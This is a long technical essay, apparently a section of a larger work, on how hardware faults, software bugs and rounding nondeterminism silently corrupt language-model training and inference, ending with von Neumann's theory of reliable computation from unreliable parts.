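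In the two remaining runs, both on node 6, the models got every question wrong, one on CosmosQA and the other on RACE. Random guessing on these multiple-choice tests would get about a quarter right, so the models had presumably stopped giving recognisable answers. On CosmosQA the loss had jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the model had no time to recover. The loss jumped similarly on nodes 4 and 7, but earlier, and those models ended with normal scores.

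Node 6 was far from the worst machine by the earlier measures. Its mismatch frequency in the forward pass through attention was about two in a billion, and its noise-to-signal ratio never went above 0.4%. Node 11 produced errors millions of times as often and never ruined a model. So we can't predict from a node's average error rate whether it will do serious damage.

Whether the other models malfunctioned depends on the standard. A model fails the reference-run standard if some of its answers changed, but a model trained on healthy hardware with a new seed would fail it too, in most cases by a wider margin. Under a written specification, a model trained on faulty hardware could pass while one trained on healthy hardware fails. If the specification required 90% accuracy on CosmosQA, the model from the healthy node would pass with 90.8% and the one from faulty Node 4 would pass with 90.3%,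 but the healthy model with the new seed would fail with 89.5%.

These models seem fine by the standard of intention, because the developer wanted a model that answers well and didn't care about the order of the examples. They also make about the usual number of mistakes. The test scores are weak evidence about safety. Node 4's model answered 5.6% of the CosmosQA questions differently, but its accuracy fell by only half a point, so nearly as many answers must have improved as got worse. A user who relies on one of the answers that got worse could still be harmed, but the same is true of the model with the new seed.

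I think the seed comparison is a strong argument against treating every hardware error in training as damage to the model. But it shows only that the usual effect is small, and no change of seed took a model's score to zero.

### When training is less forgiving

In these experiments a faulty node did all the training alone. In a large job, averaging over replicas would dilute most errors, although not a NaN. Ma and colleagues saw no sudden jumps in the loss during their short pre-training runs, but they warn that jumps might appear in longer runs or larger models. Zheng and colleagues report such jumps at ByteDance, where engineers started ten training runs on one cluster from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in at least six of them, at different steps. A defective GPU caused the jumps.

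Pei, Lausen and Karypis found in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* (2025) that training settings also affect how much harm faulty hardware does. They trained a smaller model on twelve faulty nodes. At a moderate learning rate, the worst node's final loss was only 0.17% higher than a healthy node's. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, five nodes did clearly worse, and on one the training diverged, meaning the loss never recovered. Developers would otherwise have reason to choose the high learning rate, because on healthy hardware it gave the best result of those they tried.

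Hardware errors seem to do the most harm early in training. When Pei and colleagues used the same high learning rate but started from a checkpoint that a healthy node had saved after 2,000 steps, the worst node finished within 0.05% of the healthy one. The model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) also mattered. One node gave no wrong results with the standard model but produced NaN values with a much wider one. Skipping the steps with NaN values didn't save the run, because the gradients were already growing out of control.

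### Why the position of a bit matters

As with the gradient value of 0.001 earlier, the size of the error in a stored weight depends largely on which bit flips. Take a weight of 0.75, stored either in bfloat16 or in float16, another common 16-bit format, which has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Flipping one bit gives:

| Bit that flips | Result in bfloat16 | Result in float16 |
|---|---|---|
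| Lowest fraction bit | 0.7539 | 0.7505 |
| Sign bit | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 2.6 × 10^38 | 49,152 |

Suppose the model multiplies this weight by an input of 0.1 and adds the product to thousands of others, for a total of about 2. The weight should contribute 0.075. If its lowest fraction bit is wrong in bfloat16, it contributes 0.0754. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 2 are about 0.016 apart, so rounding will usually erase the difference. If its highest exponent bit is wrong in float16, the weight contributes about 4,915, which is far larger than the rest of the sum.

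In both formats, every number between −2 and 2 has a 0 in its highest exponent bit. Nearly all weights are in that range, so flipping this bit almost always makes a weight enormous. By contrast, if the second-highest exponent bit of 0.75 flips from 1 to 0 in bfloat16, the weight shrinks to about 4 × 10^−20, or effectively zero, and losing one product out of thousands rarely matters much. This difference helps explain why most random flips do little harm and a few are disastrous. It also fits Huang and colleagues' inference experiments, in which particular exponent bits accounted for most of the damage in float16.

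### One wrong bit while the model is answering

Researchers have studied inference mostly by fault injection, which means deliberately flipping bits in healthy hardware. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the values that GPU instructions were about to use. They did this 4,000 times for each of six small models, the largest with 3.2 billion weights. One flip crashed the program or changed its output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips in the same run did so in 85.6%.

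The two figures are consistent with each flip having its own independent chance of causing trouble. If one flip leaves a run unharmed 78.3% of the time, eight independent flips should leave it unharmed 0.783^8 ≈ 14% of the time. The other 86% of runs should go wrong, which is almost exactly what Chai and colleagues found. In these numbers, the flips don't seem to make one another much worse.

Chai and colleagues counted any change in the output as silent data corruption (SDC), even a change to a single token. A bit flip that turned "the total is 40" into "the total comes to 40" would count. Because they used this reference-run standard, their 21.7% doesn't directly measure how many answers became false. Huang and colleagues scored answers for accuracy, so their results are closer to what a user would notice.

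Huang and colleagues found that models were most vulnerable to errors while processing the request and producing the first token. An error at either stage can affect every later token, through the key-value cache or through the generated text that the model takes as input. The shape of a layer also mattered, with errors shrinking in layers that turn a short list of numbers into a longer one and growing in layers that do the reverse.

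A few individual weights may matter more than any of this. In 2025 Yu and colleagues reported that some models have "super weights", and that setting just one of them to zero badly damages the model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) tested the claim on more models. It held for the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo, an open model, but not for every model. A large value is not enough to identify a super weight, since removing the largest weights had no effect in two of the models. The super weights in OLMo were identifiable by the unusually large values they produced in the layers' outputs.

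As the 0.75 example shows, a single flipped bit can set a weight to nearly zero. Random fault injection would almost never reveal the danger of this happening to a super weight. If a model with 7 billion weights has ten super weights, an experiment that flips a bit in 5,000 randomly chosen weights has about one chance in 140,000 of hitting any of them. The experiment could correctly show that the average flip does little harm and still miss the flips that would destroy the model. But a random hardware fault is just as unlikely to hit a super weight as a single injected flip is.

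### How closely do injected faults resemble real ones?

Most injection experiments flip one random bit once. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* criticises earlier software experiments for using hypothetical corruption patterns. It simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates. The resulting errors affected several bits of a number and clustered among calculations that the GPU handles as a group.

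Real defects look similar. Lei and colleagues examined the output of one faulty GPU, a table of 768 by 2,048 numbers, and found errors at regular intervals, often four in a row. They traced these to the matrix-multiplication circuits of a single execution unit, one of the many small processors inside the GPU. Another faulty GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity for a multiplication whose correct result was −8.58 × 10^20.

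Real defects can also affect only some number formats. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs that had made mistakes in matrix multiplication. All four multiplied correctly in bfloat16 and float16, and their errors were in other formats, mostly ones with more digits. But the unit that Lei and colleagues traced gave wrong results on bfloat16 inputs, so using a 16-bit format doesn't rule out such errors.

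The two ByteDance studies also differ on whether memory causes silent errors. Zheng and colleagues say that the memory in their clusters is protected by error-correcting codes and didn't cause their incidents. Lei and colleagues found a case in which memory did cause an error. A GPU stored a number during the forward pass, and one bit had changed by the time the backward pass read it, but the error-correcting memory didn't report a fault. Injecting a single flipped bit into stored data is therefore a realistic way to simulate at least some faults.

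The main difference is probably repetition. Flipping one bit in one run imitates a transient fault, but all the faults that Lei and colleagues detected came from lasting defects. A defective GPU that answers users' requests can make the same kind of mistake whenever it processes numbers that trigger the defect.

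## How can software make a network malfunction when the hardware is sound?

A software bug can cause the same error on every machine that runs the program, while a defective GPU causes errors only on its own machine. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, had three such bugs at once in August and September 2025. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces all three to the software that delivers the models to users, not to the models themselves.

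### Three bugs at once

The first bug made the routing software send some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for a coming version of the service that would accept up to a million tokens of input. From 5 August, it misrouted about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to these servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users whose first request went to the wrong server usually stayed on it for follow-up questions. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, while others noticed nothing. The postmortem doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers.

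The second bug corrupted the output. On 25 August engineers installed a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI accelerators. An optimization meant to save time then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Someone who asked a question in English might get an answer with a Thai word in the middle, or code with an obvious syntax error.

The third bug was in a compiler. To choose the next token, the serving software turns the model's scores into probabilities and draws at random from the most probable tokens. Anthropic's models calculated these probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler was allowed to do some of the operations in 32 bits, which the chip handles faster. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4004 and 0.4010. Both round to the same bfloat16 number, so the tokens are tied in bfloat16, but the second is more probable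 in 32 bits. When this mismatch gave different results for which token was the most probable, the software sometimes left that token out of the draw.

Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the workaround, which had also been hiding a different bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) and certain models. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

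| Bug | Began | Ended | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Fix deployed on 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 28 August on Opus 4 and 4.1, 2 September on Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Token selection | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | 4 September on Haiku 3.5, 12 September on Opus 3 | Not published |

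Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. They would probably have missed the routing bug anyway. Even if every misrouted answer had been wrong, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and detecting a drop that small requires many thousands of test answers. The bug would also affect a test only if the test went through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run its evaluations continuously on the production systems.

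Users noticed the problems, but their reports were hard to interpret. Early reports looked like the usual complaints, and later ones contradicted one another because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected the increase with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, did not add Opus 3 to the affected models until 12 September, more than two weeks after the bug began.

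Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints from spring 2026 to three changes to the Claude Code product, and says that the serving layer underneath was unaffected. One of the changes, shipped on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can take account of why it made an edit. The change should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself. The change had passed several code reviews, automated tests and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. Engineers took over a week to find the cause, partly because an unrelated change hid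 the bug in most of the sessions they tried.

The other two changes worked as written. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and the other told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm from the word limit, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, the score on one fell by 3%. Neither change caused a malfunction by the standard of a written specification, but users had a different standard. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

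### Training bugs that leave the loss looking normal

A serving bug does no lasting harm to the model, and engineers can undo it by restoring the old software, but a training bug affects the weights. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects 88 training errors that had raised no alarm and describes in detail one that affected BLOOM, a 176-billion-weight model that Hugging Face trained in 2022.

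BLOOM was too large for one GPU, so the software split most layers across a group of GPUs. Each GPU in the group held a full copy of the small normalization layers, which keep the numbers in a workable range. These copies should have stayed identical, since every GPU was supposed to apply the same gradient to them, but a bug made the optimizer clip the gradients for these layers on the first GPU only.

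Suppose two GPUs each hold a copy of a weight of 1.000. The gradient is 5 and clipping should reduce it to 1, but only the first GPU clips it. With a learning rate of 0.001, subtracting the learning rate times the gradient gives 0.999 on the first GPU and 0.995 on the second. The next step starts from these different values, and nothing corrects the difference.

The loss looked normal, presumably because the rest of the model was learning to work with the mismatched copies. The damage shows only when someone merges the pieces into a single file, which holds only one copy of each layer. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. BLOOM's developers found the problem after ten days, while investigating another error. Accounts differ on how long the repair took. The paper by Jiang and colleagues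 gives nine more days in one place and twelve days for diagnosis and repair in another, while conference slides by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give four.

Copies of a model can also drift apart because the software never synchronises them. PyTorch averages the copies' gradients using hooks, which are small functions attached to the model. One PyTorch bug lost the hooks when a program moved the model. In another case, a user's program bypassed the hooks by calling an inner part of the model directly. In both cases, each copy learned only from its own text.

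Wrong scaling is easier to overlook, since every copy gets the same wrong update. The loss should be an average over all the tokens the model is learning from. Suppose one replica has 100 such tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 with an average loss of 1. The correct average is 1.1. A program that averages the two averages gets 1.5, because it counts each token on the first replica nine times as much as each token on the second. Training continues and the loss still falls, but the model learns too much from the first replica's text. Other scaling errors have a similar effect. For example, if a program doesn't reset the gradient after a step, every later update also includes the old gradients.

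Jiang and colleagues traced 32% of their 88 errors to users' own code and another 32% to training frameworks. Hardware and its drivers accounted for 12%, and compilers for 8%. The compiler figure may be low partly because few people have looked for compiler errors, which *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) describes as critical but understudied. Testing the model's design before training would therefore catch few of these errors. *torchtest2* (2026), which describes a tool for such tests, reports that the tool cannot catch 15 of 18 silent errors from the TrainCheck collection because they were in the code surrounding the model.

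Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to catch such errors during training. It infers rules, called invariants, by observing small training programs that work correctly, then checks those rules during the real job. One rule might be that unsplit layers must have the same weights on every GPU. A run on two GPUs was enough for TrainCheck to infer the rule that BLOOM's training had broken.

Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real errors that they had reproduced. It detected 18 of them within one training step of the error's first effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size found two, both in models that had stopped learning entirely. TrainCheck missed a step-counting error that ended a run early and a function that corrupted the model while saving it. This is a good result, but someone had already found and understood all 20 errors, so we can't infer much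 from it about how many unknown errors TrainCheck would miss. In a talk the following year, *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang (2026) said that the monitoring of training still relies on coarse, noisy signals.

Two newer systems suggest that silent bugs are common. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 13 combinations of new models and training frameworks at Amazon and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At ByteDance, *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect run with a reference run to find the first operation whose result differs by even one bit.

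In one of their cases, an alert went off after more than 3,000 steps of a training run on about a thousand GPUs. Engineers spent five days switching settings and replacing kernels without finding the cause, which was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of several parallel calculations finishes first. It had corrupted a few numbers on one GPU, and at the step where the run first went wrong, the loss differed from the correct value by only 0.00001. The engineers estimate that the diagnosis took 15 minutes with OpGuard. The bug had been in a PyTorch kernel for seven years.

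### Why identical requests get different answers

OpGuard can treat a one-bit difference as suspicious only because its users first remove the differences that correct software produces. Most of these come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results.

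This doesn't yet explain why the same question can get different answers, because a computer could add the numbers in the same order every time. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argues that the order varies during inference mainly because the server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many people are using the service. It argues that the common explanation, that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for inference, because the kernels that a language model normally uses to produce an answer give identical results for identical batches. When a server is busy and the batch is large, each core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. When there are few requests, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each long sum among several cores and adds their partial results at the end, which changes the order of addition.

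To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model. The software always picked the most probable token, so there was no deliberate randomness. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". At many points in a long answer, the top tokens are almost equally probable, and a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the software picks.

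The remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the deterministic software was slower. The standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, the first deterministic version 55 and an improved one 42. Thinking Machines Lab had done little to optimise the new kernels, so the gap may narrow. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the serving program SGLang has since adopted the same approach.

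### When training and inference software disagree

The choice between "Queens, New York" and "New York City" is harmless to a user who reads one answer, but differences of this kind can ruin a reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually use a fast inference engine to write the answers and a separate training engine to compute the gradients. Both load the same weights, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they give the same token different probabilities because they differ in their kernels, order of addition and precision. Even two engines that both store results in bfloat16 can disagree, because one may round after each of two operations and the other only after the second,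 as *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) points out.

The training method assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers. If a slightly different model wrote them, the gradient is biased. The usual correction, importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution by a weight:

weight = probability in the training engine / probability in the inference engine

If a token has a probability of 0.12 in the training engine and 0.10 in the inference engine, the correction multiplies its contribution to the update by 1.2. Developers often cap this weight so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate the update. The correction is incomplete because it accounts for the difference in each token's probability but not in the probability of the text before it. If the training engine gave every token in a 1,000-token answer 1.001 times the probability that the inference engine did, it would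 give the whole answer 1.001^1000 ≈ 2.7 times the probability. In practice, the training engine's probabilities are higher for some tokens and lower for others, so the differences partly cancel.

Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems in three ways. Without any correction for the mismatch between the two engines, the reward collapsed partway through, and the loss jumped at around step 318. Training went smoothly with importance sampling, and also without it when the engines matched bit for bit. The lab ran each method only once, so the exact step means little, but *FP8-RL* (2026) also names instability and collapse as consequences of the mismatch.

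Arithmetic causes only part of the mismatch. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this part stays roughly constant during training. Another part arises when the inference engine is still generating answers with older weights, and more exact arithmetic can't remove it.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) observes that, even with a perfectly corrected gradient, training finds the weights that work best in the training engine, but other weights might work better in the inference engine, which produces users' answers. It proposes using float16 in both engines, since its three extra fraction bits make rounding steps eight times smaller than in bfloat16. In models that send tokens to specialised sub-networks, a rounding difference can also change which sub-networks process a token. *FP8-RL* describes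 a method for these models that records the choice during inference and repeats it in training.

### Is the variation a malfunction?

If any of the 80 answers about Feynman were used as the reference run and an exact match were required, at least 922 of the 1,000 answers would count as malfunctions. That standard seems too strict, because the model's design specifies which numbers to add but usually not in which order, and "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both true. Engineers therefore often treat two results as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance.

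But a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding errors may also hide bugs. Zhou and colleagues note that a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in the scores for the next token but serious in a number that scales everything else. They tested this on 20 failures in ByteDance's training jobs. With its usual controls, OpGuard found the first operation to go wrong in every case. When they removed the controls and ignored differences below 0.00001, it located that operation exactly in only ten cases, and with a tolerance of 0.001 in only seven. They also tried an earlier checker, *TTrace* (2025), which bases its tolerance on a mathematical bound for rounding errors. It flagged 11 of the 20 failures and missed those in which only a few numbers were slightly wrong. The comparison is a little unfair because TTrace is designed to use a reference run on a single device, which only four of the 20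 cases had.

Wen and colleagues keep a tolerance but measure how large it needs to be. For one step's gradient, they calculate the same noise-to-signal ratio that Ma and colleagues used for faulty hardware, and fail the software if the result is more than four times the normal noise. Where a tolerance could hide a known kind of fault, they deliberately insert that fault and require the check to catch it. Errors below the limit still pass. If the normal noise were 1%, the limit would be 4%, and 14 of the 15 faulty nodes that Ma and colleagues studied would have passed.

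A difference within tolerance in one part of a system can also cause a failure in the next. The compiler that Anthropic used was allowed to calculate in 32 bits, and the 32-bit results were, if anything, more accurate than the bfloat16 ones. But comparing the two made the best token disappear.

The alternative is to remove the permitted variation, so that any remaining difference needs an explanation. Zhou and colleagues fix the random numbers, the choice of kernels and the order of additions across GPUs. They deliberately don't fix the timing of parallel calculations, because a correct kernel should give the same result whatever the timing. Whether a difference counts as a bug is still partly a matter of choice. They describe the causes of 11 of the failures in detail, and in one case a different network layout had only changed the order of addition. The engineers counted this as a failure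 because they needed two runs to match, but someone who only wanted an accurate model might not have.

Exact repeatability also can't reveal a bug that the reference run shares. Wen and colleagues try to avoid this by taking their references from outside the code they are testing. But the reference for the step check is the model's own published code, which some frameworks also run, so a mistake in it would appear on both sides of the comparison.

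## What does the theory of error correction guarantee, and on what assumptions?

Shared bugs also limit majority voting, the simplest way to correct a computation. Suppose three copies of a program answer a yes-or-no question, each copy is wrong 1% of the time, and the system goes with the majority. If the copies err independently, the majority is wrong only when two or three of them happen to be wrong at once. With p for the error rate of one copy:

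probability of a wrong majority = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.01 this is 0.0298%, about 34 times lower than for a single copy.

Now suppose that 5% of the errors come from common-cause failures, which affect every copy at once, as a compiler bug would. All the copies are then wrong together 0.05% of the time, and adding more copies cannot reduce the error rate below that.

| Copies | Wrong majority if all errors are independent | Wrong majority if 5% of errors strike all copies |
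|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.0298% | 0.077% |
| 5 | 0.00099% | 0.051% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.050% |

Going from three copies to seven cuts the error rate by a factor of almost 900 in the middle column, but by only about a third in the last column. Both columns also rest on the assumption that the votes are always counted correctly.

### Why is a stored message easier to protect than a calculation?

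Copying everything is a wasteful way to protect information. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Defect Tolerance*, point out that one extra bit can protect many unrelated bits. Suppose we store the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1, and add a fifth bit, also a 1, to make the number of 1s even. If the third bit becomes unreadable, the remaining four contain three 1s, so the missing bit must be a 1. Codes with more check bits, like the one in error-correcting memory, can also repair flipped bits.

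In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved the noisy-channel theorem, which sets the limit on what such codes can achieve. Any unreliable line between a sender and a receiver has a capacity, which depends on how noisy the line is. At any rate below the capacity, there are codes that make the chance of a wrong message as small as anyone likes, but no code can do this at a rate above it. Below the capacity, the sender can reduce errors by using a code with longer blocks, without adding more check bits per bit of message. A line that flips 1% of its bits at random has a capacity of about 0.92 bits of message per transmitted bit, so 1,000 transmitted bits can carry some 900 bits of message almost without error. Sending every bit three times would carry only 333, and about one in 3,400 of those would still be wrong.

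Shannon assumed that the equipment at both ends of the line works perfectly.

A computation is harder to protect, partly because it changes the data. Suppose a computer combines the words 10 and 11 with a bitwise AND, which outputs a 1 wherever both words have a 1. The result is 10. The check bits that make the number of 1s even are 1 for the word 10 and 0 for the word 11. Combining these with AND gives 0, but the correct check bit for the result is 1. Applying the same operation to the check bits therefore doesn't reliably produce a valid check bit for the output. Computing a new check bit from the output wouldn't reveal a gate error, because the new bit would match whatever the gate produced.

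The circuits that correct errors can also fail, in storage as well as in computing. Peter Gács (1989), in *Self-Correcting Two-Dimensional Arrays*, reports that *n* unreliable memory cells can hold a number of bits proportional to *n*, for a time that grows exponentially with *n*, even if the correcting circuits are unreliable. The number of cells per stored bit therefore stays constant however large the memory is, while the classical designs for computing need more and more redundancy as the computation gets longer.

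### Who corrects the corrector?

If the part that counts the votes can fail, it seems to need its own corrector, which would need another, and so on without end. The 1968 paper *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* describes the usual form of the problem, which is to take a system that sometimes computes wrongly and design a reliable one that performs the same computation with the same types of component. The design therefore can't include a perfect vote counter.

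The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed that the regress does no harm if the parts are reliable enough. He first considered what happens when nothing corrects the errors. For example, if a bit circulates in a loop and has a 1% chance of flipping on every pass, it is right only 57% of the time after 100 passes, and eventually it is no better than a coin toss. Von Neumann stressed that the output of such a machine becomes irrelevant, which is worse than being wrong, because one could reverse the answers of a machine that was always wrong.

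He then considered a majority gate, a component that takes three bits and outputs the value that at least two of them share. Suppose all three inputs should be the same, each is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent. The chance that most of the inputs are wrong is the same as in the voting example:

q = 3p² − 2p³

The gate itself is noisy, and with probability e it outputs the opposite of what it should. The output can then be wrong in two ways. Either most inputs are wrong and the gate works, which has probability q(1 − e), or most inputs are right and the gate fails, which has probability (1 − q)e. (If the inputs are wrong and the gate also fails, the two mistakes cancel.) Adding these gives:

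output error = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

Now let the outputs of three such gates, each with its own separate inputs, feed another majority gate, and repeat this stage after stage. Starting with inputs that are wrong 10% of the time, the formula gives:

| Stage | Error if gates fail 1% of the time | Error if gates fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.74% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 1.40% | 27.2% |
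| 3 | 1.06% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 1.03% | 33.7% |
| 20 | 1.03% | 47.4% |

The error rate settles at about 1.03% with good gates, however many stages follow, but drifts towards one half with bad gates.

To find the boundary between the two cases, it helps to measure how much better the signal is than a coin toss. Call this lead d, so that d = 1/2 − p. Substituting it into the formula gives:

new lead = (1 − 2e)(1.5d − 2d³)

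When the lead is small, the d³ term hardly matters. The vote then multiplies the lead by 1.5, and the gate's own noise multiplies it by 1 − 2e. The lead can grow only if 1.5 × (1 − 2e) exceeds 1, which requires e to be less than 1/6. At 1/6 or above, every stage shrinks the lead and the information gradually disappears. Below 1/6, the lead settles at a fixed value above zero.

No part has to be perfect, including the correctors, because each stage uses voting to remove most of the errors that reach it, including those made by earlier correctors. Results of this kind, called threshold theorems, show that unreliable parts can compute reliably as long as each part's error rate is below a fixed value.

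The exception is the last gate, because no later stage can correct its errors. If it fails 1% of the time, the output will be wrong at least 1% of the time, however well the rest of the circuit works. Von Neumann avoided this limit by delivering the result on many lines at once, so that no single gate determines it. But a person or device must then work out which value most of the lines carry, and any mistakes made in that step again limit how reliable the result can be.

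The limit of 1/6 is also a best case, because it applies when all three inputs should agree. The inputs to a computing gate often should differ, and then one wrong input can make the output wrong. Circuits must therefore alternate between computing and voting, and the computing steps lower the gate failure rate that the circuit can tolerate. The first complete network for which von Neumann could prove control of errors required gates that fail less than 0.73% of the time, although he noted that this figure had no absolute significance.

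The limit depends on the type of gate. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) gives an exact limit of (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%, for two-input gates in circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Wider majority gates tolerate more noise. Sun (2025) derives a formula in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* by which the limit rises from 1/6 to about 23% for five inputs and 30% for nine. But a wide gate can't make its output more reliable than the gate itself, and in practice a gate with more inputs may well fail more often.

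Noise also sets limits that no circuit design can overcome. Sun explains a result by William Evans and Leonard Schulman, who calculated how much information about an input can survive each noisy gate. If gates have three inputs and fail more than about 21% of the time, no circuit of any shape can compute reliably once it has many inputs. Below that limit, a noisy circuit still needs more layers than a perfect one, at least about 4% more if three-input gates fail 1% of the time and nearly 70% more if they fail 10% of the time.

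### What does reliable computation cost?

Von Neumann's first construction triples the circuit for every layer of computation, so a calculation with 160 consecutive steps needs about 3^160 times as many parts. He observed that this is more than the estimated number of electrons in the universe.

His second construction, multiplexing, needs far fewer components. It replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same bit. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Each computing step is followed by a restoring step, in which majority gates compare wires from the same bundle and bring a bundle that is, say, 90% on back to nearly 100%. The wires have to be shuffled between steps, because copies of one gate's output share its errors and a vote among them would correct nothing.

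For gates that fail 0.5% of the time, von Neumann estimated how often a multiplexed gate would malfunction:

| Wires in a bundle | Probability of a malfunction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 5,000 | 4 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^−10 |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10^−19 |

Von Neumann applied this to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds. To run eight hours between errors, the computer would need bundles of about 14,000 wires, which he considered impractical with the technology of the time. But making the bundles 25% larger would make the machine about 1,600 times more reliable.

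Suppose a computation has w operations and should fail no more than 1% of the time. It is enough for each operation to fail with probability at most 0.01/w. Because the failure probability falls roughly exponentially with the size of the bundle, the size only has to grow with the logarithm of w. In von Neumann's example, a computation ten times as long needs about 1,100 more wires per bundle, an increase of 8% on 14,000. Each of the w operations needs a number of parts proportional to log w, so the whole computation needs a number proportional to w log w. Von Neumann left some steps to intuition, such as how to shuffle the wires, but later researchers, including Nicholas Pippenger in 1985, made the argument rigorous with the same growth in the number of parts.

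Logarithmic growth makes very long computations feasible in theory, but the redundancy still starts at thousands of parts for every one. Tang and colleagues say that the high redundancy has limited the practical use of this line of work. Today's chips, unlike von Neumann's vacuum tubes, make so few silent errors that copying every gate thousands of times to remove them would be extremely wasteful.

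Testing can find a permanent defect, and engineers can then replace the part instead of outvoting it. They can't combine spare parts the way they combine bits, because a multiplier and an adder have no sum. But Tang and colleagues show that parts can share spares if there are fewer types than parts. For example, suppose there are three components, each of which may be either of two types. Surviving any two defects requires six spares if each component has its own two, but only four if every spare is connected to all three components. If every component may be of a different type, sharing doesn't reduce the number of spares.

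### Can unreliable parts maintain the correcting structure?

Von Neumann's designs assume that gates can fail but wiring cannot. The bundles, the shuffling and the order of computing and restoring steps follow a fixed plan that faults cannot alter. Gács adds that the plan requires connections too intricate for three-dimensional space unless some wires get longer and longer, and it isn't realistic to assume that a very long wire is as reliable as a short one.

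Gács therefore worked with cellular automata, which are grids of identical cells. At each step, every cell updates its state by the same rule, using only the states of its nearest neighbours. Random faults can put any cell into any state. A good rule has to preserve information for a very long time despite these faults and without any protected wiring.

Every part of such a machine has to correct errors all the time. Gács explains in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* that running two copies side by side and comparing them now and then isn't enough, because in a large machine both copies will almost certainly have suffered faults between one comparison and the next.

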